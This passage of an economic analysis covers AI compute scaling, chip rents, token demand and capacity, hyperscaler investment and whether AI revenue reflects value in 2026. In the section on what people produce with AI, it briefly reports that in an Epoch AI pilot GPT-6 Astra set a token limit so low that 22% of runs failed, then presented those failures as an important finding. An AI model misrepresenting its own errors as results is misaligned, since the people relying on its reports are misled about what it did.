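Extra reasoning cannot supply information that the model never took in, such as which way an arrow in an image points. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on their easy questions, counting a question as correct only if the model answered four versions of it correctly four times each. Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions, although it used over 200 times as many reasoning tokens across the whole test. Errors in visual perception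 accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all 18 models.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had got wrong, so the questions are not typical of everyday use. The difference between text and images is still informative because they selected both in the same way. Not all models benefited overall from more reasoning. Gemini 4 Neon used about 12 times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with no measurable gain.

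*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a similar problem with missing information in an astronomy task, where agents estimated redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score was *R²*, which is one for perfect estimates, zero for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. When the agents had no information about the task, a longer time budget lowered their average score from −0.43 to −0.71, probably because they went further with a wrong approach. When they knew what form the answer should take, more time raised it from −0.61 to −0.38. When they had the full procedure, they matched the reference result regardless of the time allowed.

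Long runs can also go wrong because an agent has to work from its own accumulated history. Li and colleagues found that agents often improved for a while, then gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right with a smaller budget. Summarising the history or adding advice from a stronger model raised the scores but did not prevent the decline. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. The agents improved faster than independent attempts at first but later fell behind, so several shorter sessions could achieve more with the same budget. Teams of agents also have difficulty dividing the work. In one case, agents built the same feature twice even though one had posted a note claiming it.

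Generating more options at each step can fail to help. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents that used websites succeeded 83.3% of the time with a single plan and action, and 80.6% with eight times the budget. The drop is small and may be noise, but the agents clearly didn't improve enough to justify the extra compute.

### Which tasks can use more compute

The most useful property a task can have is a quick and accurate way to check the work, because it lets an agent discard failures and correct mistakes as it goes. The agent also needs the information that the answer depends on, and its attempts must vary enough that some may succeed. Long tasks with many checkable steps can use the most compute. Searching a large program for security flaws and looking for a formal proof both have all these properties. Advice to a patient may need only a short answer, and it is hard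 to check without asking a doctor or waiting a long time to see the outcome.

Whether a buyer should pay for more compute also depends on the value of success. Suppose that solving a task is worth *V*, a token costs *c*, and each doubling of the token budget *B* adds *b* to the chance of success, as in AISI's security tasks. One more token then adds *b* ÷ (*B* ln 2) to that chance, so increasing the budget is worthwhile until

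*c · B = V · b ÷ ln 2*

If a solution is worth $1,000 and each doubling of tokens adds three percentage points to the chance of success, the buyer should be willing to spend up to about $43. The actual bill will often be lower, because a run can stop as soon as it succeeds. The $43 limit does not depend on the token price, so if the price halves, the buyer should use twice as many tokens and spend the same amount. The price elasticity of demand is therefore one while the gains continue at this rate, and falls towards zero when they stop.

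If compute gets cheaper, such tasks could use much of the new capacity without buyers spending more on each one. For total spending to grow, buyers would need more tasks, more valuable tasks, or models that gain more from each doubling of compute. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do, which would raise *b* and the amount worth spending.

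## Demand measured against capacity

Even if buyers are willing to pay more for each task, owners of AI chips recover their costs only if total demand keeps pace with new capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the newest chips could produce, compared that with several measures of demand, and concluded that a shortage was probably near. Companies trying to rent chips were already struggling to find them. But by the end of November, some rents were falling and some sellers had servers they could not find customers for.

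### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI based its estimate on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which accounted for about 40% of the combined rated speed of the world's AI chips. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of them by the end of 2025. Epoch assumed that every rack runs Kimi K2.6 and gives each user at least 35 tokens a second, roughly the slowest speed that feels acceptable. It also assumed that each request produces 1,000 tokens of output from an input of 8,000 tokens for general use, 25,000 for typical coding agents and 128,000 for long coding sessions.

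Consider a GB200 rack that serves *B* users at once with the shortest of these requests. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Fetching the model's 500 gigabytes of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds for each output token, or 0.87 seconds for all 1,000 tokens, however many users share the fetches. Fetching the stored results adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. The chips can calculate for some requests while they fetch data for others, so the slower process determines the total time in milliseconds:

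*T = max(1.5 · B, 869 + 0.5 · B)*

The rack produces 1,000 tokens for each user in that time. It produces about 11,000 tokens a second with 10 users, 109,000 with 100 users, and 667,000 with 869 users, where output levels off. Longer inputs need much more arithmetic, so output levels off at about 130 users when each request has 25,000 tokens of input.

Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI adjusted its predictions to fit 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. The predictions fit best with chips reaching 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second. The estimate for all the racks together is 6 billion output tokens a second with medium inputs, compared with 20 billion for short inputs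 and 500 million for long ones. Even the fastest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the estimate depends on the same losses applying at a larger scale.

Two other simplifications skew the estimate in opposite directions. It leaves out other chips, which provide 60% of computing power, and it assumes that every GB200 and GB300 serves users, although AI labs use half or more of their compute for research and training.

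The choice of model matters more. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a leading model when Epoch AI wrote, cost 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charged about twice its costs and that Kimi's price was close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token would require nearly four times as much spending on compute as a Kimi token, so the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many GPT-5.5 tokens.

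The 3.4-fold yearly growth in capacity is for a fixed model and input length. It matches the growth in the chips' combined arithmetic speed, which eventually limits capacity because memory speed is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year.

### What the demand figures count

Nobody directly measures how many tokens people want, so Epoch AI estimated demand from several indirect figures. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services, probably counting input as well as output. If requests had eight times as much input as output, about 130 million of these were output tokens. The newsletter Exponential View put the total for all suppliers at around 5 billion tokens a second, or fewer than 600 million output tokens at the same ratio. The newest Nvidia chips alone could have produced over 30 times that many output tokens from short requests.

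Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's software engineers would use if those who use AI daily matched the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers matched Meta's or Apple's figures, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

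| Input per request | Capacity (output tokens a second) | Share needed for 0.2–4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 1–20% |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3–67% |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 40–800% |

Whether capacity was short therefore depends on the length of requests and on which estimate of demand is right. The highest estimate is hard to believe. It treats Apple's spending limit as actual use. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 every day, their employers would pay about $1.5 trillion a year. The estimate also assumes they would spend the money on Kimi K2.6. At the prices of Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, $300 buys only 5 million output tokens, which lowers the estimate from 4 billion tokens a second to about 800 million.

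Epoch AI's case for a coming shortage relies more on growth. Both Google's token count and Exponential View's total had been growing about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to capacity was rising by a factor of 2.9 a year. At that rate, with medium inputs, demand would overtake capacity in less than five months if it started at 4 billion tokens a second, and in just over three years if it started at 200 million.

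However, the capacity figure is for one fixed model, while the token counts cover a changing mix of models, some of them very small. If suppliers processed ten times as many tokens in a year when capacity for a fixed model rose 3.4-fold, they must have made up the remaining factor of 2.9 in other ways. They could have used smaller or more efficient models, filled idle chips, or moved chips from other work. The counts include only tokens that were supplied, so they show that use grew quickly but not that people wanted more than they got.

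Developers also cut token prices during the period, so some of the growth was a response to lower prices rather than a rise in demand at a fixed price. Many of Google's tokens went into the summaries above its search results, which readers don't pay for. Efficiency gains also complicate the comparison, because better small models replace some use of large ones but make new tasks worth doing. Epoch AI acknowledges these problems and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

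Epoch AI predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Token prices have fallen instead, although chip rents rose in 2026.

### Sold-out chips and rising rents

AI companies responded to the shortage partly by rationing. Anthropic reduced its users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to work at other times. But flat-fee subscribers pay nothing for an extra token, and some would use up any quota, so quotas are weak evidence that users would cover the cost of more chips.

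The rental market gives better evidence because its customers pay for every hour. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that by March that year customers could hardly find an H100, an H200 or the newer B200 to rent for any length of contract. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to start running before August or September. Some renters divided their clusters and sublet the parts.

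Suppliers that rent out chips by the hour usually change the price only when their machines are nearly full or too empty, so occupancy responds to demand sooner than price does. Most of the market is on longer contracts, which SemiAnalysis tracks by surveying more than 100 suppliers and customers each month and checking their answers against actual deals. By this measure, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals and sells research to investors, which gives it an interest in an active market.

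Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Most observers had expected rents for the older H100 to fall with the arrival of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and do the same computation at much lower cost. If rents had followed the cost of hardware, which falls by about 23% a year, they would have declined by 10% over those five months. Financial analysts had criticised cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, because they expected old chips to lose their earning power sooner.

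Even the A100, which Nvidia announced in 2020, became harder to find. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that publishes indexes of chip rents, compares March with September 2026. The A100 capacity that suppliers listed for rent by the hour grew by 13%, the share of it in use rose from 74% to 90%, and the rent rose by 20%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100 capacity at a higher price, so demand for these chips must have increased.

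One possible reason is that some models run cheaply on old chips. Ornn calculated the rental cost of output from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that uses only a small part of its weights for each token. When the chips are fully used, a million tokens cost $0.12 on an A100 and $0.27 on an H100. The comparison combines tests from different set-ups, and Ornn does not claim that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rents. But the comparison shows how an old chip can still earn money. Work such as overnight batches can run on any chip that is cheap enough per token, because nobody is waiting for the answer.

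The level of these rents is less certain than their direction because indexes measure different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals was 22% below the median advertised price of $3.53 an hour.

### Why high rents may overstate demand

Rents can also rise because new supply becomes more expensive. By early 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of memory were heading towards four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, according to SemiAnalysis, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned planned data centres. H100 rents therefore rose partly because companies did not build capacity they had planned.

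Shortages also encourage over-ordering. A startup that needs 1,000 chips and fears it will not find them may sign for 1,500, or sign for four years when it can foresee only one year of work. SemiAnalysis found smaller developers accepting contracts of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, terms that were previously unusual. Customers who already had chips refused to give them back. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rent to secure future supply. Such orders can overstate demand, since some of the chips may be surplus when they arrive.

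Scarce credit is another possible explanation for high chip rents. Many of the chips for rent belong to neoclouds, young companies that specialise in AI computing and borrow heavily to build data centres. According to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan*, most banks know little about this business and rely on a customer or guarantor with a high credit rating. A startup with a good use for 1,000 chips has no such rating, so banks will not finance a data centre on the basis of the startup's contract. The startup has to bid for whatever capacity is left over, and may pay far more than that capacity costs to supply, even if total demand is modest.

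Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what suppliers earn from contracts of different lengths, mostly using company disclosures.

| Commitment | Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | About $40 million |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google | $22–50 million (an estimate by the bank HSBC) |
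| 3 years | IREN's recent contracts | Over $20 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million |
| 5 years | Nscale's average | $13.45 million |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million |

The cost of building a megawatt of capacity, spread over five years, is $8.6–11.4 million a year. Short contracts earn about four times that, while the cheapest five-year contract barely covers it. Customers were therefore paying much more for immediate capacity than for capacity through 2031, which would be consistent with their expecting the shortage to pass. The difference may also reflect the contracts' different equipment and starting dates, and suppliers accept less for a long commitment because it protects them from a fall in rents and helps them borrow.

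Interest costs explain only a little of the difference. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, write that the neocloud CoreWeave pays 7% on nearly all its debt because most of its customers have top credit ratings, but that buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of a megawatt at $50 million. Repaying $50 million over five years takes about $12 million a year at 7% interest and $15 million at 15.5%. The extra $3 million is small next to the gap of more than $20 million between CoreWeave's short contracts and the best-paid five-year one. If credit is keeping rents high, it is mainly because cautious lenders prevent companies from building.

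High rents caused by scarce credit would still show that some customers have uses worth the money. But the customers with the most urgent needs pay those rents, so the rents are weak evidence of what the next million chips would earn. Because demand is inelastic, a small mismatch with supply can move rents a lot, and a modest surplus could bring them down quickly.

### The overhang of late 2026

Investors worried about a surplus months before there was much evidence of one. In early July, technology shares fell after a report that Meta was planning to sell computing power to other companies, which suggested that it had more than it needed. *AI computing xstock panic over Meta rumour 'erroneous', analysts say* (Cao, 2026) reports that SemiAnalysis rejected this reading and expected Meta's purchases of compute to accelerate. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports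 that shares in cloud companies dropped again in October, after a downgrade by Barclays and a warning about infrastructure spending from the research firm Gartner. Neither fall in share prices is evidence that chips were idle.

On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs that chip rents were cooling more broadly. Its main example was SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and rents chips to other companies. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that SpaceX had cut the rent for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rent.

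Six days later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply in the preceding weeks. The Information's follow-up, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, cited brokers who said that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they could use. This is consistent with over-ordering and suggests that part of the demand earlier in the year was precautionary.

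Rental price indexes had also started to fall. Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, a newsletter on AI investment, gives figures from Ornn's index of actual rentals. By late November, rent for the B300, the newest Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October. Since early November, rent had fallen 16% for the H200 and about 9% for the B200, though the B200's was still 48% higher than in late August. In the week to 28 November, however, the B200's rent rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour and rents for the H100 and H200 also rose, while the B300's fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

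SpaceX may have cut its prices early to find tenants quickly, since most of its leases are short and many of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027. The chips Anthropic gave up are also a small part of its total computing capacity. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so 50,000 of them equal about 4% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and less of what it uses now. Giving them up would also be consistent with replacing old chips with better ones.

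New American export rules may have added to supply. Since 19 November, companies have needed a US licence to use advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis expects the rules to send chips to the United States that would otherwise have gone to South-East Asia. The B300's rent had already been falling for a month when the rules took effect, so the rules cannot have started the decline unless sellers acted in advance. Any further fall they cause would be weak evidence that valuable uses are running out, because Chinese developers still want the compute but can no longer easily rent it.

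A slowdown in customers' spending would be more worrying for chip owners. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI use has surged while spending on it has slowed sharply, because token prices have plunged. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business-payments company Ramp, said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest because cheap models could do much of their work. Ramp's data cover only its own customers' payments, but heavy users are the most likely to know which tasks need an expensive model.

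Phillips infers that AI is becoming less profitable to supply because chip rents have risen during the year while token prices have fallen, but profitability also depends on how many tokens a chip produces in an hour. Between late August and late November, the B200's rent rose by 48% and Anthropic's token prices fell by 49%. For rent to stay the same share of token revenue, each chip would have had to produce 2.9 times as many paid tokens an hour. Better software and smaller models might achieve some of that, but nearly tripling output in three months would be exceptional. Unless Anthropic managed it, its margins on chips rented at current prices shrank. Chips on older contracts would have cost it less.

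### What the forecasts assume

According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Each new generation of chips is faster, so computing capacity will grow by more than the 43% rise in shipments forecast for 2027.

Long-term rents indicate how fast the market expects a chip to lose value. Ornn publishes estimated rents for contracts of up to five years and uses them to calculate the implied rent for the fourth and fifth years alone.

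| Chip | Announced | Five-year rent as a share of one-month rent | Implied rent in years four and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 80% | 74% |
| H100 | 2022 | 60% | 47% |
| H200 | 2023 | 44% | 33% |
| B200 | 2024 | 54% | 31% |
| B300 | 2025 | 54% | 43% |

If rents fell by 23% a year, in line with the cost of hardware, they would be at 35% of today's level after four years. The implied rents are slightly below that level for the H200 and B200, and somewhat above it for the H100 and B300. Participants in the rental market therefore seemed to expect an ordinary decline from high rents, rather than a lasting shortage or a collapse, when Ornn published the estimates in August and September. These figures are closer to informed opinion than to market prices, because Ornn's analysts produce them and nobody can trade at them.

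People often cite consultancies' longer forecasts as evidence of future demand. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* (2025) projects demand for 156 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity in 2030, 125 of them added from 2025 onwards at a cost of $5.2 trillion. Its other scenarios range from 78 added gigawatts and $3.7 trillion to 205 gigawatts and $7.9 trillion. The scenarios differ in how quickly they assume people will adopt AI, so the figures are estimates of what it would cost to serve a given level of demand, not evidence that customers will pay for it.

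McKinsey's central forecast also implies slower growth than the recent pace. A rise from 31 gigawatts to 156 in five years is growth of 38% a year. Even if each watt delivered 50% more computation every year, total computing capacity would only double annually. Demand on this scale would not absorb capacity that kept tripling every year until 2030.

Bain's *Technology Report 2025* examines whether customers could pay for the computing power it assumes will be needed. It extrapolates the growth in computing needs to about 200 additional gigawatts by 2030, which would take around $500 billion of investment a year. Bain calculates from the usual ratio of investment to sales that cloud companies would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain that investment. It estimates that the money customers could redirect from their existing computer budgets and from savings made possible by AI would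 fall $800 billion short. The rest would have to come from new products, or from work that AI makes more valuable than Bain allowed for.

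## Whether paid use produces value

Customers paid OpenAI and Anthropic about $27 billion between July and September 2026. In the same three months, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion, much of it in data centres and chips. Buildings and chips earn money for years, so the gap doesn't prove that the investment is wasteful, but revenue will have to grow a great deal to justify it. Revenue is also only a partial test of value, because buyers may misjudge what the work is worth or gain at someone else's expense.

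### Revenue and investment in 2026

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Revenue, April–June 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2025 | about $3.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.6 billion |

Together, OpenAI and Anthropic earned about five times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI's figures come from press reports collected in 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), and Anthropic's come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

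Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not fully comparable. Suppose a customer buys $100 of AI services through a cloud company that keeps $20. Anthropic would count the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI, in some sales channels, would count only its $80 share. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These customers' spending is better evidence of willingness to pay than heavy use by flat-fee subscribers.

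*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four large technology companies expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. Some of this investment has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter went to its cloud business. The return on AI investment is also hard to isolate in cloud companies' accounts. Amazon says that customers who spend more on AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing, so its AI sales alone would understate what the investment earns.

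The companies have so far paid for much of this from their other profits, but they now have less cash to keep doing so. Over the past year, the four had $62 billion left after investment, 70% less than the year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the latest quarter.

### A break-even calculation

A rough calculation shows how much revenue would cover one year's investment. Suppose the four companies invest $730 billion in 2026. Google put about 65% of its recent infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, whose useful lives range from seven to 40 years. The calculation applies this split to all four companies, gives the buildings 20 years and requires a return of 10% a year. The annual payment needed to recover one dollar over *n* years at a return of *r* is

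*a = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))*

This is 23.0 cents for servers and 11.7 cents for buildings, so the whole investment costs about $139 billion a year.

Running costs add to this. At Jensen Huang's figure of $50 million per megawatt, $730 billion buys 14.6 gigawatts of capacity. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour would cost about $10 billion a year. Allowing another $10 billion for staff and repairs brings the annual total to about $159 billion.

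AI companies also have to pay for staff and other expenses out of their revenue. Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its third-quarter revenue on computing and came close to breaking even. If computing takes 60% of revenue across the industry, final customers must pay $159 billion ÷ 0.6, or about $265 billion, a year. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $108 billion a year, and part of that has to pay for capacity built before 2026.

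| Change to the assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $265 billion |
| Only three quarters of the investment is for AI | $199 billion |
| Servers last four years instead of six | $333 billion |
| Server rents fall 23% a year, in line with hardware costs | $379 billion in the first year |
| Computing takes 40% of AI companies' revenue instead of 60% | $397 billion |

Falling rents are the most realistic of these changes, and they mean that owners need to recover most of the cost early.

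The required revenue also grows with each year of investment. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably invest $1 trillion in 2027. On the original assumptions, the two years' investments together would require about $630 billion in revenue a year, nearly six times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. Some of this will come from other sources, including Google's sales of its own models and any advertising income that AI adds at Google and Meta. But the calculation also leaves out investment by Oracle, SpaceX, the neoclouds and Chinese companies.

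### Payments between AI companies

Adding up the revenue of every company in the industry would greatly overstate what users pay. Suppose a law firm pays an AI developer $100. The developer pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company pays Nvidia $40 for chips. The three suppliers report $200 of revenue, but only $100 came from outside the industry.

Investment between the companies makes it even harder to see how much users pay. Amazon and Google rent computing capacity to Anthropic, sell its models to their cloud customers and own shares in it. If an investor gives a developer $10 billion and the developer spends it on the investor's computers, the investor records $10 billion of sales even if no customer has bought anything from the developer. Chipmakers have similar arrangements. Nvidia, for example, has a five-year contract to rent capacity from IREN, a data centre company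 that fills its sites with Nvidia's chips.

These arrangements can be sensible. Carmakers lend money to people who buy their cars, and a chipmaker may be better placed than a bank to judge whether a data centre will find tenants. The danger is that if investors stop funding a developer that loses money, its suppliers lose sales and their shares in it lose value at the same time.

The developers' accounts give some idea of how much of their suppliers' revenue depends on investors. In the third quarter, customers' payments covered 97% of Anthropic's operating costs but only about 48% of OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure is probably too high, because it is based on an adjusted loss, which usually leaves out some costs, such as stock-based pay. Suppliers that rely on OpenAI therefore depend heavily on its ability to keep raising money. Some of the developers' customers are themselves start-ups that resell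 AI inside their products and pay for it partly with investors' money.

Anthropic's suppliers are relying on its future growth. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) lists Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Broadcom among the companies it has promised to pay. These contracts reflect the demand Anthropic expects from its customers, and they will be worth much less to the suppliers if demand falls short.

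### Token contests and idle chips

Some of the tokens that companies pay for produce little or no value. In early 2026, some technology companies displayed rankings of employees by token use, and people began to call the pursuit of high usage "tokenmaxxing". Huang said that an engineer earning $500,000 should use $250,000 worth of tokens a year. Such rankings and targets give employees a reason to leave agents running on work that nobody needs.

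Companies soon changed course. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards in May and that Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Other firms now steer employees towards cheaper models by default. Epoch AI used Meta's 60 trillion tokens in a month to estimate how many tokens software engineers might want. That figure probably dates from when the leaderboard was still running, so it may overstate what Meta's employees needed.

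Spending data from Ramp, a business-payments company, show the same shift. Between early August and September, the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%. In August, the 1% of firms that spend the most cut their spending per employee by nearly 10%. These firms provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses.

AI can still be valuable if firms move to cheaper models, since a firm that gets the same work done for less is better off. But the move hurts anyone who invested expecting buyers to pay for the best model for every task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks, and they expect AI's effects to become even more concentrated in a few fields, such as chip design and finance.

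Sherman (2026) makes another claim about waste, concerning the chips that ordinary companies own, in an opinion article titled *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle*. The figure is easy to misinterpret. It could mean that 95 chips in 100 never run, or that all 100 run for an average of 72 minutes a day. In the second case, the company might need all 100 at the same time and so be unable to sell 95 of them. Measures of use also differ. Software can report a chip as busy whenever a program is running on it, even if the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

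A chip that does useful work 5% of the time costs 20 times as much per useful hour as one that is always busy, so many ordinary companies that use their chips this little would do better to rent. The 5% figure doesn't represent the whole industry, because five large technology companies own most of the world's AI compute, and neoclouds, AI developers and governments own part of the rest. If ordinary companies' chips really are idle, these companies will most likely buy fewer chips and share rented ones, so the world would need fewer chips for the same work.

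### What people produce with AI

Ramp's highest-spending firms pay about $7,200 per employee per month for AI, or $86,400 a year. That spending is worthwhile if AI raises the value of an employee's work by more than 17% for someone who costs $500,000 a year, or 43% for someone who costs $200,000. Controlled studies give some idea of whether gains of this size are realistic, although most tested tools far weaker than today's.

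*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Workers with the assistant, which suggested replies during online chats, resolved 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced workers gained the most, while the best benefited little. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised experiments on 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with access to an early code-completion tool finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

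In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. So buyers can sincerely report large benefits from a tool that slows them down.

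METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its estimates pointed towards a speed-up, but they were unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. That reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful to them. AI agents can now complete much longer tasks, so neither the slowdown METR first found nor the gains from early assistants is a good estimate of what firms get from AI at the end of 2026.

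Tests of finished work use more recent models. Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best models met 65% of those standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Some failures were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

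Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score almost equally on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so giving them more compute to check their work may not help much.

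AI that scores 82% may save less than 82% of the work, because someone still has to find and correct its mistakes, which can take longer than redoing the task if the errors are subtle. On the other hand, the test leaves out some of AI's successes. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and that work is now partly automated. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, October *Epoch Brief*), all from one research organisation, so the results are weak evidence about other jobs.

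The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on a wider range of work, using paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with the work of a professional whom a client paid. When the index began, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, but Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Better software around the model contributed to the increase. A client would still have to reject about five results in six, although newer models would probably do better.

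These results suggest that AI produces value in some paid work, but usually with a person checking and correcting its output. The time people have for this limits how much compute a firm can use well. When models complete a task reliably enough to need no review, the firm can run them as often as the results are useful, so small improvements in quality could greatly increase demand for compute.

### Why value and revenue differ

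Buyers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it. OpenAI has over 100 million paying users, and consumers provide about half of its revenue, or roughly $17 per paying user per month. Someone willing to pay $40 gets $23 of value that doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts. If competition halves the price, OpenAI earns less from that person, but the service is still worth $40 to them.

Free results widen the difference between AI's benefit to society and the revenue it earns, so investment can benefit society and still lose money for the investors. Chess players study their games with the Stockfish engine for free, and Malawi's farmers may benefit from AI weather forecasts without paying for them. A mathematical proof or scientific discovery can help people for decades after the computation that produced it, but the company that supplied the chips earns rent for that computation only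 once.

Revenue can also exceed the value to society, especially when buyers compete for a fixed prize. Suppose two shops each make a profit of $5 million, and either could take $2 million from the other by spending $1 million on AI-generated advertisements. Each shop makes $1 million more by advertising than by not advertising, whatever the other does. If both advertise, the effects cancel out and each is left with $4 million. The AI supplier receives $2 million, but nobody else is better off unless the advertisements told customers something useful.

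Spam is worse because it harms people who never agreed to take part. A sender may profit from a million AI-written messages if only a few people respond, while everyone else loses time or pays for a better filter. The filter is valuable to its owner, and if it also runs on AI, both sides' spending counts as AI revenue. Job applications can work similarly when applicants use AI to send more of them and employers use AI to sort the extra ones. Nobody has measured what share of AI spending goes on contests like these, so total revenue could be above or below the value to society.

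### Whether the investment is a bubble

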